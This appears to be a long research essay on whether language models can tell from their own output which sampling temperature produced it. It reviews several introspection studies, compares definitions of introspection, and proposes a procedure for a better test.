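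The experiment tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash in June 2025, at temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Each model answered nine prompts three times at each of the 21 temperatures, for a total of 567 replies per model. The outcome measured was how often each model reported a high temperature.

All four models nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one. The subject mattered less, though three models answered HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. A model that based its answers only on whether the prompt asked for "crazy" or "factual" would be right exactly half the time, because each style appeared equally often at temperatures above and below 1.

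The result is compatible with Comșa and Shanahan's examples. When the prompt leaves the style open, a higher temperature can produce a more fanciful sentence, so a model that judges temperature by style will sometimes be right. Style becomes misleading when the prompt specifies it. An investigator who finds a text often doesn't know what style its prompt requested, so a language model's opinion that the text "looks high-temperature" may reflect the prompt more than the sampler.

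Song and colleagues excluded replies without a valid HIGH or LOW and don't report how many. If most came from temperatures near 2, the exclusions removed some of the replies in which the temperature was most obvious. An investigator could count an unreadable reply as a sign of high temperature, but that would be the investigator's inference, not the model's report.

Lovre's experiment made this confusion less likely, because the story prompts were all similar and open-ended. The experiment is worth repeating with requests for both a sober news report and a surreal fairy tale, to see whether GPT-4's guesses still follow the temperature.

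### Creative text and improbable text

The models seem to apply a common description of temperature, that high values make text "creative". Gemini's reply to the second prompt listed creative and varied responses as a sign of a high temperature, and its reply about the largest land animals gave the lack of creative elements as the reason for answering LOW. The description is imprecise because temperature changes how often the sampler picks improbable tokens, and whether a token is improbable depends on the prompt.

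The three-word example can show how this leads to the wrong answer. "Roof" was much more likely at $T=2$ than at $T=0.5$, so its appearance was evidence of a high temperature. Now suppose the prompt asks for a crazy sentence, and this reverses the logits of "mat", "sofa" and "roof" to 0, 1 and 2. "Roof" then has a probability of 0.87 at $T=0.5$ and 0.51 at $T=2$, so it becomes weak evidence of a low temperature. A reader who infers a high temperature because a cat on a roof is unusual has not accounted for the prompt's request.

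The models in Song and colleagues' study had the request in their context, so in principle they could have allowed for it. They would have had to estimate how surprising the sentence was for a crazy sentence about elephants, rather than for a sentence about elephants in general.

Even with a fixed prompt, creativity is a poor guide to temperature. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, readers rated stories by Llama 2-Chat 70B on a scale from 1 to 5, and novelty ratings rose by only about 0.3 points per unit of temperature. Temperature had no significant effect on how typical the stories seemed or how well their sentences fitted together.

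Very high temperatures can make text seem less creative. In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to respond to 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. They showed GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro the three responses to each prompt in random order and asked them to rank the responses by creativity, penalising incoherence. GPT-4o ranked the response at 1.5 last for 499 prompts, and Gemini ranked it last for all 500.

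The two judges separated the lower temperatures much less reliably. Counting ties as half, GPT-4o ranked the response at 0.8 above the one at 0.3 for about 58% of prompts, and Gemini did so for about 57%. Three of the researchers ranked the responses to 150 of the prompts without seeing the temperature labels. They also put the response at 1.5 last almost every time, but their average ranks for 0.3 and 0.8 were nearly equal.

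Going by the study's rankings, someone who assumed that the more creative text had the higher temperature would do slightly better than chance when choosing between 0.3 and 0.8, and would almost always be wrong when choosing between 0.8 and 1.5. Nobody in the study actually guessed the temperature.

The sampled tokens help explain the sudden change. At a temperature of 0.3, every sampled token was among the model's 100 most likely, and at 0.8 all but about one in 1,100 were. At 1.5, 88% of the tokens were outside the top 200. The word fragments, broken grammar and switches of language in text like this are better signs of a high temperature than vivid imagery. Someone who asks a model to judge a text could tell it to look for these errors and ignore how imaginative the content is. Neither Comșa and Shanahan nor Song and colleagues tried such an instruction.

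### When the answer comes from the same sampler

In the elephant prompt, the model samples its judgement at the same temperature as the sentence. Suppose that after the reflection, HIGH has a logit 2 higher than LOW's, and no other token is plausible. The model will answer HIGH 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, but only 79% of the time at 1.5. The same judgement therefore gives less reliable answers at high temperatures. At 1.5, the reflection may also turn to nonsense before the model reaches an answer, as it did after Comșa and Shanahan's second prompt.

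Lovre's design avoids this by sampling every guess at a temperature of 1. Greedy decoding would also work, and would give the same judgement each time, apart from small variations on some hosted services. Unlike greedy decoding, repeated sampling shows how uncertain the judgement is, since 14 votes for HIGH and 11 for LOW indicate more uncertainty than 25 votes for HIGH. But repeating the judgement doesn't add evidence about the text. If the model mistakes a crazy style for a high temperature, most of the 25 votes will repeat the mistake.

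When a model judges its text in a separate request, the experimenter has to paste that text in and could paste in different text instead. Kind (2025), in *Raising the Bar for LLM Introspection*, describes a thought experiment in which a model runs at a high temperature, but someone has already filled in the start of its reply with the plain sentence about the largest land animals and a paragraph concluding that the temperature is low. The model only has to add the last word, which will probably be LOW. Kind didn't run the experiment, but the expected result follows from how sampling works, because the inserted text contains no trace of the current setting.

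The same problem can arise by accident. If a user edits a model's earlier reply, or switches to another model or temperature mid-conversation, a question about "your temperature" refers to the current setting, while most of the evidence comes from an earlier one. Asking which temperature produced a specific passage is clearer.

### Low settings and favourite answers

At low temperatures, different settings produce nearly the same text. Lovre excluded values below 0.5 because GPT-4's stories at those settings were all very similar to the one at 0. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* describes an attempt to collect five different stories at each of seven temperatures. At 0.001, the researchers could get only one besides the greedy story. If a model reports "0.2" for such a text, the text can at most show that the temperature was low.

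A question with only two possible answers makes inferring temperature look easier than it is, especially when the two settings are as far apart as 0.5 and 1.5. Many systems run between 0.6 and 1.0, where the differences are subtle. "High" and "low" are also ambiguous without a reference point. A temperature of 0.9 is low on a scale from 0 to 2 but high on a scale from 0 to 1, so the prompt should state the dividing line.

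Models may also tend to give certain answers regardless of the text. Lovre noticed that GPT-4 tended to guess round numbers, so many of its guesses were equal. A strong bias can look like accuracy if the test is unbalanced. If a model answered HIGH 80% of the time regardless of the text, it would be right about 80% of the high-temperature texts and 20% of the low-temperature ones. A test with mostly high-temperature texts would therefore give it a high score. Reporting accuracy separately for each temperature setting would reveal this bias.

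For numerical guesses, a similar check is to compare the model's error with that of a constant guess, such as 0.8.

### Choosing between two texts

Lovre wrote that a better version of the experiment would show the model two stories and ask which had the higher temperature. No one seems to have published such a test. (The 73% figure comes from comparing separate numerical guesses, and GPT-4 never saw two stories together.)

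Asking a model to choose between two texts has several advantages. The task doesn't require knowledge of what a typical text at 0.7 looks like, and a bias toward round numbers can't affect the result. If both texts answer the same prompt, the requested style is also the same, so differences between them are more likely to come from the temperature. The result is the percentage of correct choices, which can be compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

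A model might still pick whichever text comes first, so the experimenter should show each pair in both orders. Even then, a story sampled at 0.7 may by chance be stranger than one sampled at 1.0. Testing many pairs would show how often this happens, but wouldn't make any single judgement more reliable.

The rankings that Parupudi and colleagues collected suggest that a model would probably have little trouble telling Llama-3.1-8B text sampled at temperature 1.5 from text sampled at 0.8 if the prompt told it to look for incoherence. Pairs at 0.3 and 0.8 would be a much better test, because the study's readers had little success separating them.

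### Newer models and other settings

No one seems to have published a replication with 2026 models. Song and colleagues presented their paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, but had run the tests a year earlier. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) cites their study and Comșa and Shanahan's when discussing what models can know about themselves. It states that an outside model can infer the temperature from the prompt and the text, but the accuracy in Song and colleagues' second study was no better than chance.

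Newer models might do better, since they have probably seen more examples of text at known temperatures. But testing this on the leading hosted models has become harder, because several no longer let users change the temperature. Open models are more practical, and would also let the experimenter calculate the maximum-likelihood estimate for each text. That estimate would show how much information about the temperature the text contained, and so how much of it the model had failed to use.

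No published study seems to have asked a model which top-k or top-p setting produced its text. These settings would probably be harder for a model to identify than temperature, since a single text is weak evidence that a cutoff was in use.

Cutoffs can also make a model's report of its temperature less accurate. The Llama 2-Chat stories were sampled with top-k = 50 at temperatures up to 2, and readers still found them fairly easy to follow overall. A model that treated broken text as the sign of high temperature would probably call many of those stories low-temperature. Song and colleagues don't state which top-k or top-p values applied in their tests. If the providers' defaults included a cutoff, the highest temperatures would have been harder for any reader to recognise. A new study should record all the settings and vary the cutoff and the temperature separately.

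## What a model could know about its settings that a reader could not

A model's report of the temperature used for its own story can add only a limited amount to a careful reading of the text. The model seems well placed to judge because its network computed the probabilities behind every word, but decoding settings act after that computation and affect the network's later computation only through the chosen tokens.

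### Why the activations add nothing to the tokens

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a pass through a language model as text → hidden states → text. The hidden states, or activations, are the numbers the network's layers compute from the input. The decoding settings act only on the second step, from hidden states to text.

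Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the generated tokens, $W$ the weights and $S$ the settings. The activations used to choose token $t$ are

$$h_t=f_W(x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

$S$ does not appear on the right-hand side. Someone who saw only the activations could still learn something about $S$, because $S$ influenced the tokens and the tokens determine the activations. But someone who already has the prompt, the tokens and the weights can calculate the activations, so seeing them adds nothing:

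$$P(S \mid x, y, W, h)=P(S \mid x, y, W)$$

The settings and the activations are conditionally independent given the prompt, the tokens and the weights, written $S \perp h \mid (x,y,W)$.

In the earlier example, the sampler picks "roof" with a probability of 9% at $T=1$ and 19% at $T=2$, so seeing "roof" roughly doubles the odds in favour of $T=2$. The network then computes the same activations for "The cat sat on the roof" whichever temperature produced it, so the activations don't change the odds any further. They may reflect how unlikely "roof" was, but a reader with the weights can compute that too.

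A reader with the same weights, all the tokens and enough computation can match any self-report. The simplest way is to give a second copy of the model the same conversation and ask it the same question, because the copy computes the same probabilities for every possible answer.

The model's weights may also contain information about its settings learned in training, such as its provider's default temperature. A reader without the weights can often find the same information in the provider's documentation.

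Geiping (2026) notes in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that rounding differences, which can make greedy decoding vary, also affect the activations. A copy may therefore differ slightly from the original, but the rounding carries no information about temperature unless it depends on temperature, as it could if a service sent high-temperature requests to different hardware.

Even then, the model would have to detect tiny numerical differences. Geiping trained models to report which "expert", one of several parallel subnetworks in a layer, had ranked highest for a given token. When two experts were nearly tied and rounding decided the order, the models usually named one of the two but could only guess which had ranked higher.

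### The answer is also a draw

If the program samples the model's answer at the unknown temperature, the answer is new evidence about that temperature. Suppose the model gives "LOW" a logit of 4 and each of 200 other words a logit of 0, and the experimenter counts any of those other words as "HIGH". Without a cutoff, the program returns "LOW" 94% of the time at $T=0.5$ and one of the other words 93% of the time at $T=1.5$. The report would usually be right, although the model computed the same logits in both cases and inferred nothing from the earlier text.

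The answer is one more token, so a reader gets this evidence too unless they see only the earlier text. Sampling every answer at a fixed temperature, as Lovre did with GPT-4, removes this difference between readers.

### The right reference model

The writing model's own weights are the right reference for estimating temperature, because they determine how probable each word was. A person, or a program running a different model, has to guess those probabilities. Most readers don't have the weights, can't see all of the tokens or don't have enough computation.

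*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) discusses a similar advantage in studies where models explain their own activations better than other models can. It argues that this advantage follows from the architecture, since each model already works with its own representations and any other model has to learn to interpret them. The same explanation would apply if a model estimated its own temperature better than another model could.

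The model loses this advantage if the reader has its weights. With a hosted model, the reader can instead paste the prompt and text into a new conversation with the same model. Comșa and Shanahan point out that any language model can take over another's conversation history and continue as if it had been in the conversation from the start.

Even with the right weights, a model may be unable to put its probabilities into words. Geiping trained a small open model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, to answer questions about the probabilities it had computed at earlier tokens. The table compares its accuracy with that of a simple lookup, which gives the most frequent answer for the same token and type of question.

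| Question about an earlier position | Lookup | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token that came next, as a whole percentage | 26% | 36% |
| Entropy of the prediction, in bits | 22% | 54% |
| Most likely token other than the one that followed | 14% | 68% |

A likelihood estimate of temperature needs the first two quantities, and the trained model was only somewhat better than the lookup at the first. Geiping didn't ask about temperature, so it is unclear whether a model could combine such answers into a useful estimate. A reader with the weights can compute both quantities.

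### Hidden reasoning

If a model's hidden reasoning is sampled with the same settings as its visible text, the reasoning gives the model extra evidence about those settings that the reader can't see. The earlier estimate for Llama 3.1 8B was that 200 visible tokens leave the temperature uncertain by about 0.06. Another 5,000 tokens of reasoning, if equally informative, would reduce this uncertainty to about 0.01.

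The model loses this advantage if the reader can also see its reasoning, and may lose it if the software deletes old reasoning before the user asks about the temperature.

Song and colleagues suggest that if a model answered a question about its temperature by silently writing some text and assessing it, a third party could prompt the model for text and assess that instead. The third party would have to query the system at the same settings, so someone who has only an old document can't do this.

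### Reusing earlier computation

When a model writes a story, the software stores part of the network's computation for each token and reuses it when processing later tokens. Suppose the story has 500 tokens and a question about its sampling temperature has 20. The network has to process only the 20 question tokens before answering, while a reader starting from scratch has to process all 520. With a tight enough limit on computation, the reader couldn't finish the story.

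The stored computation may not contain what the model needs. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, the model can use what each layer stored about earlier tokens when it processes later ones, but it computes the final logits after the last layer and does not keep them in this store. Few layers also remain to process information from a late layer.

Tang and colleagues tested whether small models could report signals from earlier in their own computation, such as the activation of a single neuron. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports were accurate on natural text. But when the researchers replaced the signal with a different value, reports of signals from late layers at earlier tokens were no better than chance. The models had evidently learned to predict the signal from clues in the text instead of reading it.

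Training on replaced values made the reports follow the actual signal much more often, mainly for middle layers and positions. Models can therefore learn to reuse some earlier computation, but an accurate report doesn't show that they have done so.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) suggests that a model can also do this without special training. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as Claude Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added a pattern representing "bread" to the activations from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional.

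A similar check for words the network had considered unlikely might help infer the sampling temperature. But nobody seems to have tested this, and a second copy of the network reading the same unaltered text would compute the same activations.

The reader can avoid the extra work if the service shares its stored computation or, better still, the logits for each position. With a vocabulary of 128,000, testing one candidate temperature on 500 positions then takes 64 million exponentials, while an 8-billion-parameter model performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations to process one token. A reader with saved logits could therefore produce a better estimate than the self-report, with less computation.

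### Models that choose their own temperature

A neural network can control the settings instead of a person. In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) added a small network that reads the model's activations before each token and controls the temperature. It first determines at random whether to change the current temperature. If so, it draws a new value between 0.6 and 1.5, with probabilities that depend on the activations. After training, it tended to set higher temperatures around words such as "assume" and "consider" and lower ones during calculations.

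Here the activations influence the temperature, so a reader who has the text and the weights, including those of the added network, can use the activations to estimate the temperature before seeing the next token. A reader who has only the text can't calculate the activations.

Neither the model nor a reader can calculate the result of the random draws. Zhou and colleagues record each chosen temperature in a training log, but the model has access to those values only if the software puts them into its context. A reader given the same log would have the same information.

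An AI agent may also choose the temperature for another model by writing it into a request. The request stays in the agent's context as ordinary text, so the agent can report the value with certainty, as can anyone else who sees the request.

### A case where the text is not enough

The conditional-independence argument doesn't rule out every kind of self-knowledge. Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into them, then added the activation pattern for a concept to the network. The prompt, tokens and weights then no longer determine the activations, so a reader may be unable to recover the concept. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, before it had affected any of their output.

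Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent replies, depending on the layer, and in none of 30 trials without an injection. It was much worse at naming the injected concept, and three-quarters of its specific wrong guesses were "apple".

Singh and colleagues found that several models also reported an injection when an ordinary prompt had pushed them toward a concept, so the models may only have detected that something was unusual. Still, unlike an ordinary temperature setting, an injection leaves a trace inside the network that the text doesn't contain.

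### Comșa and Shanahan's definition

Researchers largely agree on how temperature reaches a self-report but disagree on whether a correct report counts as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan require that the report accurately describe an internal state and that a causal process link that state to the report. In their elephant example, the temperature affects the sentence, and the model reaches its answer by reasoning about that sentence. They call a correct answer a minimal case of introspection, but don't take it to imply that the model is conscious.

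The causal requirement excludes reports that only imitate human ones. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini how it had written a poem, its answer included reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. A model that outputs HIGH at every temperature also fails the requirement, even when HIGH is correct.

Many philosophers would object that introspection is direct, whereas Gemini had to study its own output. Comșa and Shanahan reply that it is disputed whether human introspection is direct. On some accounts, people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting behaviour. A person might explain a recent action, imagine what they would do next, or talk the situation through in their head.

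Comșa and Shanahan take no position on which account is right for humans. They argue that if self-interpretation can count as introspection in people, a model's reliance on its own text doesn't rule out introspection. They would also accept reasoning that the user never sees.

This argument supports a broad use of the word, but it is no reason to think the model's answer is better than a reader's. If people interpret their own behaviour as they interpret others', their only advantage over an observer may be extra evidence, such as an inner monologue. Hidden reasoning could give a model the same kind of advantage.

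### The thermometer and the third party

Song and colleagues object to Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, shows them the thermometer when they wake up, and asks whether they have a fever. The person answers correctly, and their body temperature caused that answer through the thermometer. Song and colleagues read the definition as covering this case, but few people would call it introspection.

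Asking the person adds nothing, because the experimenter can read the thermometer too. The same practical objection applies to the model, even though the model writes the text it judges, whereas the experimenter took the thermometer reading. Comșa and Shanahan deliberately asked for the sentence and the judgement in a single reply, to make it more plausible that one entity was responsible for both, but the experimenter can still read the sentence.

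Song and colleagues therefore require a self-report to come from a process that is more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less, and without special knowledge of the situation. The process can make mistakes, as long as those alternatives make more. Running on slower hardware doesn't count as using more computation. They want a definition that identifies when asking a model would be more useful than evaluating it from outside.

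The definition leaves open whether the computation for a self-report includes the computation used to write the text. In the example of the 500-token story, the model processes 20 new tokens to answer the question, or 520 if the story counts. If only the 20 tokens count, a reader who must process the whole story exceeds the limit on computation. If all 520 count, the reader needs no more computation than the model, and the model's advantage from reusing earlier computation disappears.

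### A stricter condition

*In-Context Neurofeedback*, by Aoki and colleagues, defines a model as having "strict privileged access" to a quantity when the model can access it because its internal states encode it, and an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts can't reliably recover it. The definition doesn't mention how much computation either one uses.

It is hard for a model to know an ordinary temperature setting that a capable observer could not recover from the text. The model's activations are enough to identify the temperature only if the text is, and in that case the observer can recover it too. *In-Context Neurofeedback* lists the sampling process among its examples of internal states, but the network can't read the sampler's settings.

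Both conditions can hold only if the observer lacks something the model has. For example, an observer who knows "only" the texts might not have access to the model's weights or its hidden reasoning.

### One correct report, different verdicts

Suppose a model writes a story at $T=1.5$ and correctly reports that its temperature was high. The table shows how the definitions apply, depending on how the model reached its answer.

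| Basis of the correct report | Comșa and Shanahan | Song and colleagues | *In-Context Neurofeedback* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible story, which other models judge equally well at the same cost | Yes | No | No |
| The visible story, which only copies of the same model judge equally well | Yes | No, if a third party can run a copy | Only if the observer can't use the weights |
| Hidden reasoning | Yes | No, if a third party can obtain and judge similar text at the same cost | Perhaps, if the reasoning doesn't count as output |
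| Stored computation, which a reader can match only at a higher cost | Yes | Yes, if the cost of writing doesn't count | No |
| A habit of always answering HIGH | No | No | No |

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what the outside reader is allowed to use. Geiping notes that this is harder to specify for software than for people. Anyone with the files can copy a model's weights exactly, whereas even a person's closest friend has a different brain. Geiping suggests limiting the reader's computation, or withholding information such as the training data or the model's initial weights.

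Other definitions exclude temperature reports more directly. Lindsey doesn't count a description as introspective if it can be inferred from the model's earlier outputs, even when no reader has seen them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) looks for computation shared between making a decision and reporting on it. In an ordinary system, the network doesn't choose its temperature, so a temperature report can't share computation with that choice. Zhou and colleagues' system might qualify if the language model could use the added network's computation in its report.

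Singh and colleagues argue that even privileged access is not enough, because a model could have it without representing its own states as states. This last requirement matters little to someone who only wants to estimate a temperature. A self-report would be useful to them if it were more accurate than any practical reading of the same text, regardless of the mechanism that produced it.

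## Testing self-reports against outside readers

In their second study, Song and colleagues tested whether a model judges its own temperature more accurately than an outside reader does. They ran it in June 2025 with the same four models as in their first study, and it still seems to be the only published comparison of this kind for temperature. The model that wrote the text had no advantage, but no reader did better than chance, so the result is only limited evidence that models lack one.

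### One set of sentences, three kinds of judgement

From their first study, the researchers kept the sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs that were sampled at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. With twelve temperatures, nine prompts and three runs of each prompt at each temperature, every model contributed up to 324 sentences, half from each end of the range. The table shows the three kinds of judgement they compared.

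| Judgement | Who judges | What the judge sees | Temperature of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | The writer, in the same reply | The prompt and its own reply so far | Same as the sentence |
| Within-model prediction | The same model, in a new request | The sentence and a description of the prompt | 0 |
| Across-model prediction | One of the other three models | The sentence and a description of the prompt | 0 |

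The description gave the type of sentence (factual, crazy or unspecified) and its subject. Every judge had to write a short paragraph and end with HIGH or LOW.

Neither self-reflection nor prediction was more accurate than a random baseline. Self-reflection was no more accurate than across-model prediction, and models judged their own sentences no better than they judged those of other models.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) correctly describes Song and colleagues' study as a test of whether a second model reading the same output does as well, whereas *In-Context Neurofeedback* implies that the outside models succeeded. Song and colleagues conclude that the models relied on general knowledge of what high- and low-temperature sentences look like, but if so, that knowledge didn't help them in this study.

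### What a result at chance can rule out

A model that could sense its temperature directly wouldn't need evidence from the sentence, so it could be right even when outside readers were guessing. If a model had been right 58% of the time, a test with 324 sentences would have had about an 80% chance of showing that it did better than a coin toss. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that none of the four models had a usable direct reading of its temperature.

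A model might also have an advantage in interpreting the text, perhaps because its own weights are the right reference for judging which words were unlikely. The study couldn't detect this advantage, because if no reader learns anything useful from the sentences, the writer and the outsiders will all score about 50%, even if the writer would do much better with more evidence.

The prompts probably explain much of the failure. Two-thirds of them asked for a factual or a crazy sentence. A judge that relies on the requested style, as the models did in the first study, gets only about half of those right. Even if it judged 75% of the remaining sentences correctly, its overall accuracy would be only 58%. Although these prompts were useful for showing that style misleads models, they are a poor way to measure how well a model can judge temperature when style isn't misleading.

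The sentences were also short, though even a short sentence can be informative at such extreme settings. Suppose a sentence has five positions where only two tokens are plausible and the more likely one leads by 2 logits. The less likely token has a 2% chance at each position at $T=0.5$ and a 21% chance at $T=1.5$. A reader who knew these probabilities and answered HIGH only when a less likely token appeared would be right about 80% of the time. The models may therefore have failed to use evidence in the sentences.

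The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the model that wrote the sentence. It sampled its answer at the same temperature as the sentence, up to 2, while the outside judges answered at 0. A high temperature makes the answer less reliable, so the model could score lower even if it judged the text equally well.

The null result is only weak evidence that a model can learn its temperature only from the text, because the result would look the same if writers were slightly better at interpreting their own text. A stronger test needs readers who score well above chance.

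### Other comparisons between models and outsiders

Researchers have found a self-advantage for some other kinds of question. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict properties of its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on examples of the first model's actual behaviour. With GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama-3, the first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did. Singh and colleagues note that the first model could have done this by simulating its own computation, working out what it would answer and then describing that answer.

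What a model would do in a hypothetical situation depends on its weights, which the second model doesn't have. An ordinary temperature setting isn't in the weights, so this result is no reason to expect that models can report their temperature accurately. It is still worth training the outside reader, as was done here, because a reader who has studied a thousand of the writer's texts, each labelled with its temperature, is much harder to beat than one who has seen none.

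Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, compared models without special training. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 questions in four tasks:

- predicting a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of the model's own answer to a prompt
- predicting which action the model would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it
- guessing a secret word from clues that the same model wrote in another conversation
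- working out which of five similarly worded questions led to a given answer

The researchers didn't let the models reason before answering, so a model couldn't write out its response and look at it. Overall, models did better on themselves than other models did on them (p = 0.021), meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time.

The advantage may not extend to every task. In a table, Naphade and colleagues list a score labelled "Self Introspection" beside the scores of ten models and compare it with the average of those ten.

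| Task | Self-introspection score | Average of the ten scores |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a word | 55% | 52% |
| Predict a choice in a dilemma | 69% | 62% |
| Guess the word from clues | 94% | 95% |
| Identify the question | 39% | 43% |

They don't explain exactly how they calculated these scores. If the first column is for models judging themselves and the second for models judging all the others too, the advantage came from the two tasks about future behaviour. Identifying the question is closer to inferring temperature, because the model has to work back from a text to something that influenced it. On that task, the models seem to have done slightly worse on their own answers, though still well above the 20% expected from guessing.

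An earlier study of grammar by Song, Hu and Mahowald bears more directly on temperature. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study compared models' stated judgements about sentences with the probabilities the models assigned to them. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* adds that similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage of judging oneself. A likelihood estimate of temperature depends on these probabilities, so a model that can't report them better than an outsider gains little from having the right weights. The finding also suggests that the outside readers in a test should include a model closely related to the writer.

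A model's advantage over an outside reader can stay hidden when the two mostly agree. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes using models' internal representations to predict whether an answer was correct. When the researchers kept only cases where models gave conflicting predictions, a model's own representations predicted correctness better than another model's on factual questions, but not on mathematics. In a temperature test, the informative texts are likewise those on which the model that wrote them and the outside reader give different answers.

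### When a simple classifier does as well

Singh and colleagues examined two experiments in which models had seemed to report on their own activations. In one, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave a model prompts that contradicted facts it had learned, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. They measured how strongly the activations favoured each answer and sorted the strengths into three groups. They then gave the model 30 labelled examples and asked it to predict the group for new cases.

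Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same labels. The classifiers received only the network's initial numerical codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and nothing the network had computed from the prompt. The table gives their accuracy.

| Model and answer measured | Model's own prediction | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, known answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, contradicting answer | 54% | 55% |
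| Gemma 3 27B, known answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, contradicting answer | 42% | 50% |

The classifiers could learn from up to 450 examples, while the model's prompt had only 30, so the comparison wasn't a fair test of skill. But it shows that the names alone contained enough information for the classifiers to match the models' performance, so the models could have succeeded without access to their own activations.

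In the other experiment, Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels before using them to define the activation pattern that the model had to report. The pattern then no longer corresponded to the meaning of the text, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

Both controls have a counterpart for temperature. A classifier given only the text shows how much an outsider can learn from the wording. Assigning temperatures independently of the prompts removes clues from the subject and style, much as shuffling removed clues from the meaning. If the classifier is as accurate as the writer, the writer's report adds little in practice, although the two may have used different clues.

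### Which models still accept a temperature

Many leading models are unsuitable for a new test because users can't set their temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for log-probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support that value, so an experimenter can't vary their temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do support it, which suggests they would accept a temperature setting with reasoning turned off.

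Some services ignore the temperature setting without returning an error, which is worse for an experimenter than rejecting it. Arslan (2026) reports in *Audit Without Verification* that Claude Sonnet 5 rejects the temperature parameter. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, requests for the same model through OpenRouter succeed, but the parameter has no effect. An experimenter could therefore collect thousands of texts labelled 0.5 and 1.5 that all came from the same setting. Every reader would score about 50%, and the experimenter might take this as evidence that models can't judge their temperature. Checking first, with repeated queries, that the setting has an effect would catch the problem.

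These limits affect other kinds of research too. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) measured how many identical items a model can count. The measurement was repeated on ten models, and nine of them had no temperature control.

Hosted services can also block changes to the conversation. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Haiku 5.5 may return an error if a request supplies the beginning of the model's reply. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a developer's code edits an earlier message and then sends back the model's reasoning from a later turn. An experimenter may therefore be unable to replace a model's text with other text. Running an open model locally avoids all these problems.

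### A procedure for a better test

The following design keeps the temperature separate from the prompt and gives every reader enough text to have a chance of succeeding. The numbers are suggestions to check in a small trial run.

1. Choose an instruction-tuned model with public weights. Turn off cutoffs, repetition penalties and hidden reasoning, and record every sampler setting. With reasoning on, the writer would have evidence that the other readers lack.
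2. Write 300 prompts, from sober news reports to surreal fairy tales, and run each at temperatures of 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3. Every style then appears equally often at every temperature. If many texts at 1.3 are garbled, lower that value.
3. Generate 400 tokens for each text, and make shorter versions from the first 25 and the first 100. If any text ends early, drop all four texts from that prompt, so that length can't reveal the temperature.
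4. After each text, ask the writer whether the temperature was above or below 0.9. Use greedy decoding for every answer, whatever the temperature of the text.
5. Put the same question to the outside readers: the same model in a fresh conversation, a close relative, and several unrelated models, including a stronger one.
6. Train a classifier on texts from other prompts. Also calculate the maximum-likelihood temperature that Mikhaylovskiy tested, using the writer's own probabilities, and count an estimate above 0.9 as HIGH.
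7. For some texts, swap in a text that the model wrote at a different temperature, and ask the question again.

The fresh conversation in step 5 can take two forms. In an exact replay, the experimenter gives a second copy of the model the same conversation, token for token. The copy should give the same answer, apart from the effects of rounding, so this mainly checks the software. In the other, the experimenter pastes the text into a user's message and asks about the model that wrote it.

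The network predicts each token in the model's own turn as part of a reply to the prompt, but it predicts text pasted into a user's message as something a user would write, so the probabilities may be quite different. This difference alone could let the writer do better than a reader of the pasted text.

The swap in step 7 tests whether the report follows the text or the original setting. Suppose the model writes a story at temperature 0.5, and the experimenter replaces it within the model's own turn with a story the same model wrote at 1.3 from the same prompt. If the model is normally right 75% of the time and relies only on the text, it should answer HIGH in about 75% of these cases. If the original setting reached the model by some other route, it should answer HIGH less often. The software must recompute the whole conversation after the swap, because stored computation would still reflect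 the first story.

Inserting another model's story into a model's own turn would test whether authorship matters. If the model judges such stories as accurately as its own, having written the text gives it no advantage.

### What each outcome would mean

The likelihood estimate is the first result to look at because it shows whether the texts contain enough evidence for the other comparisons to be informative.

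| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The likelihood estimate is no better than chance | The texts are too short, the temperatures are too close together, or the software ignored the settings. The other results can't show whether the writer interprets text better. |
| The likelihood estimate does well, but every model is at chance | The text contains evidence that the models can't extract by reading. |
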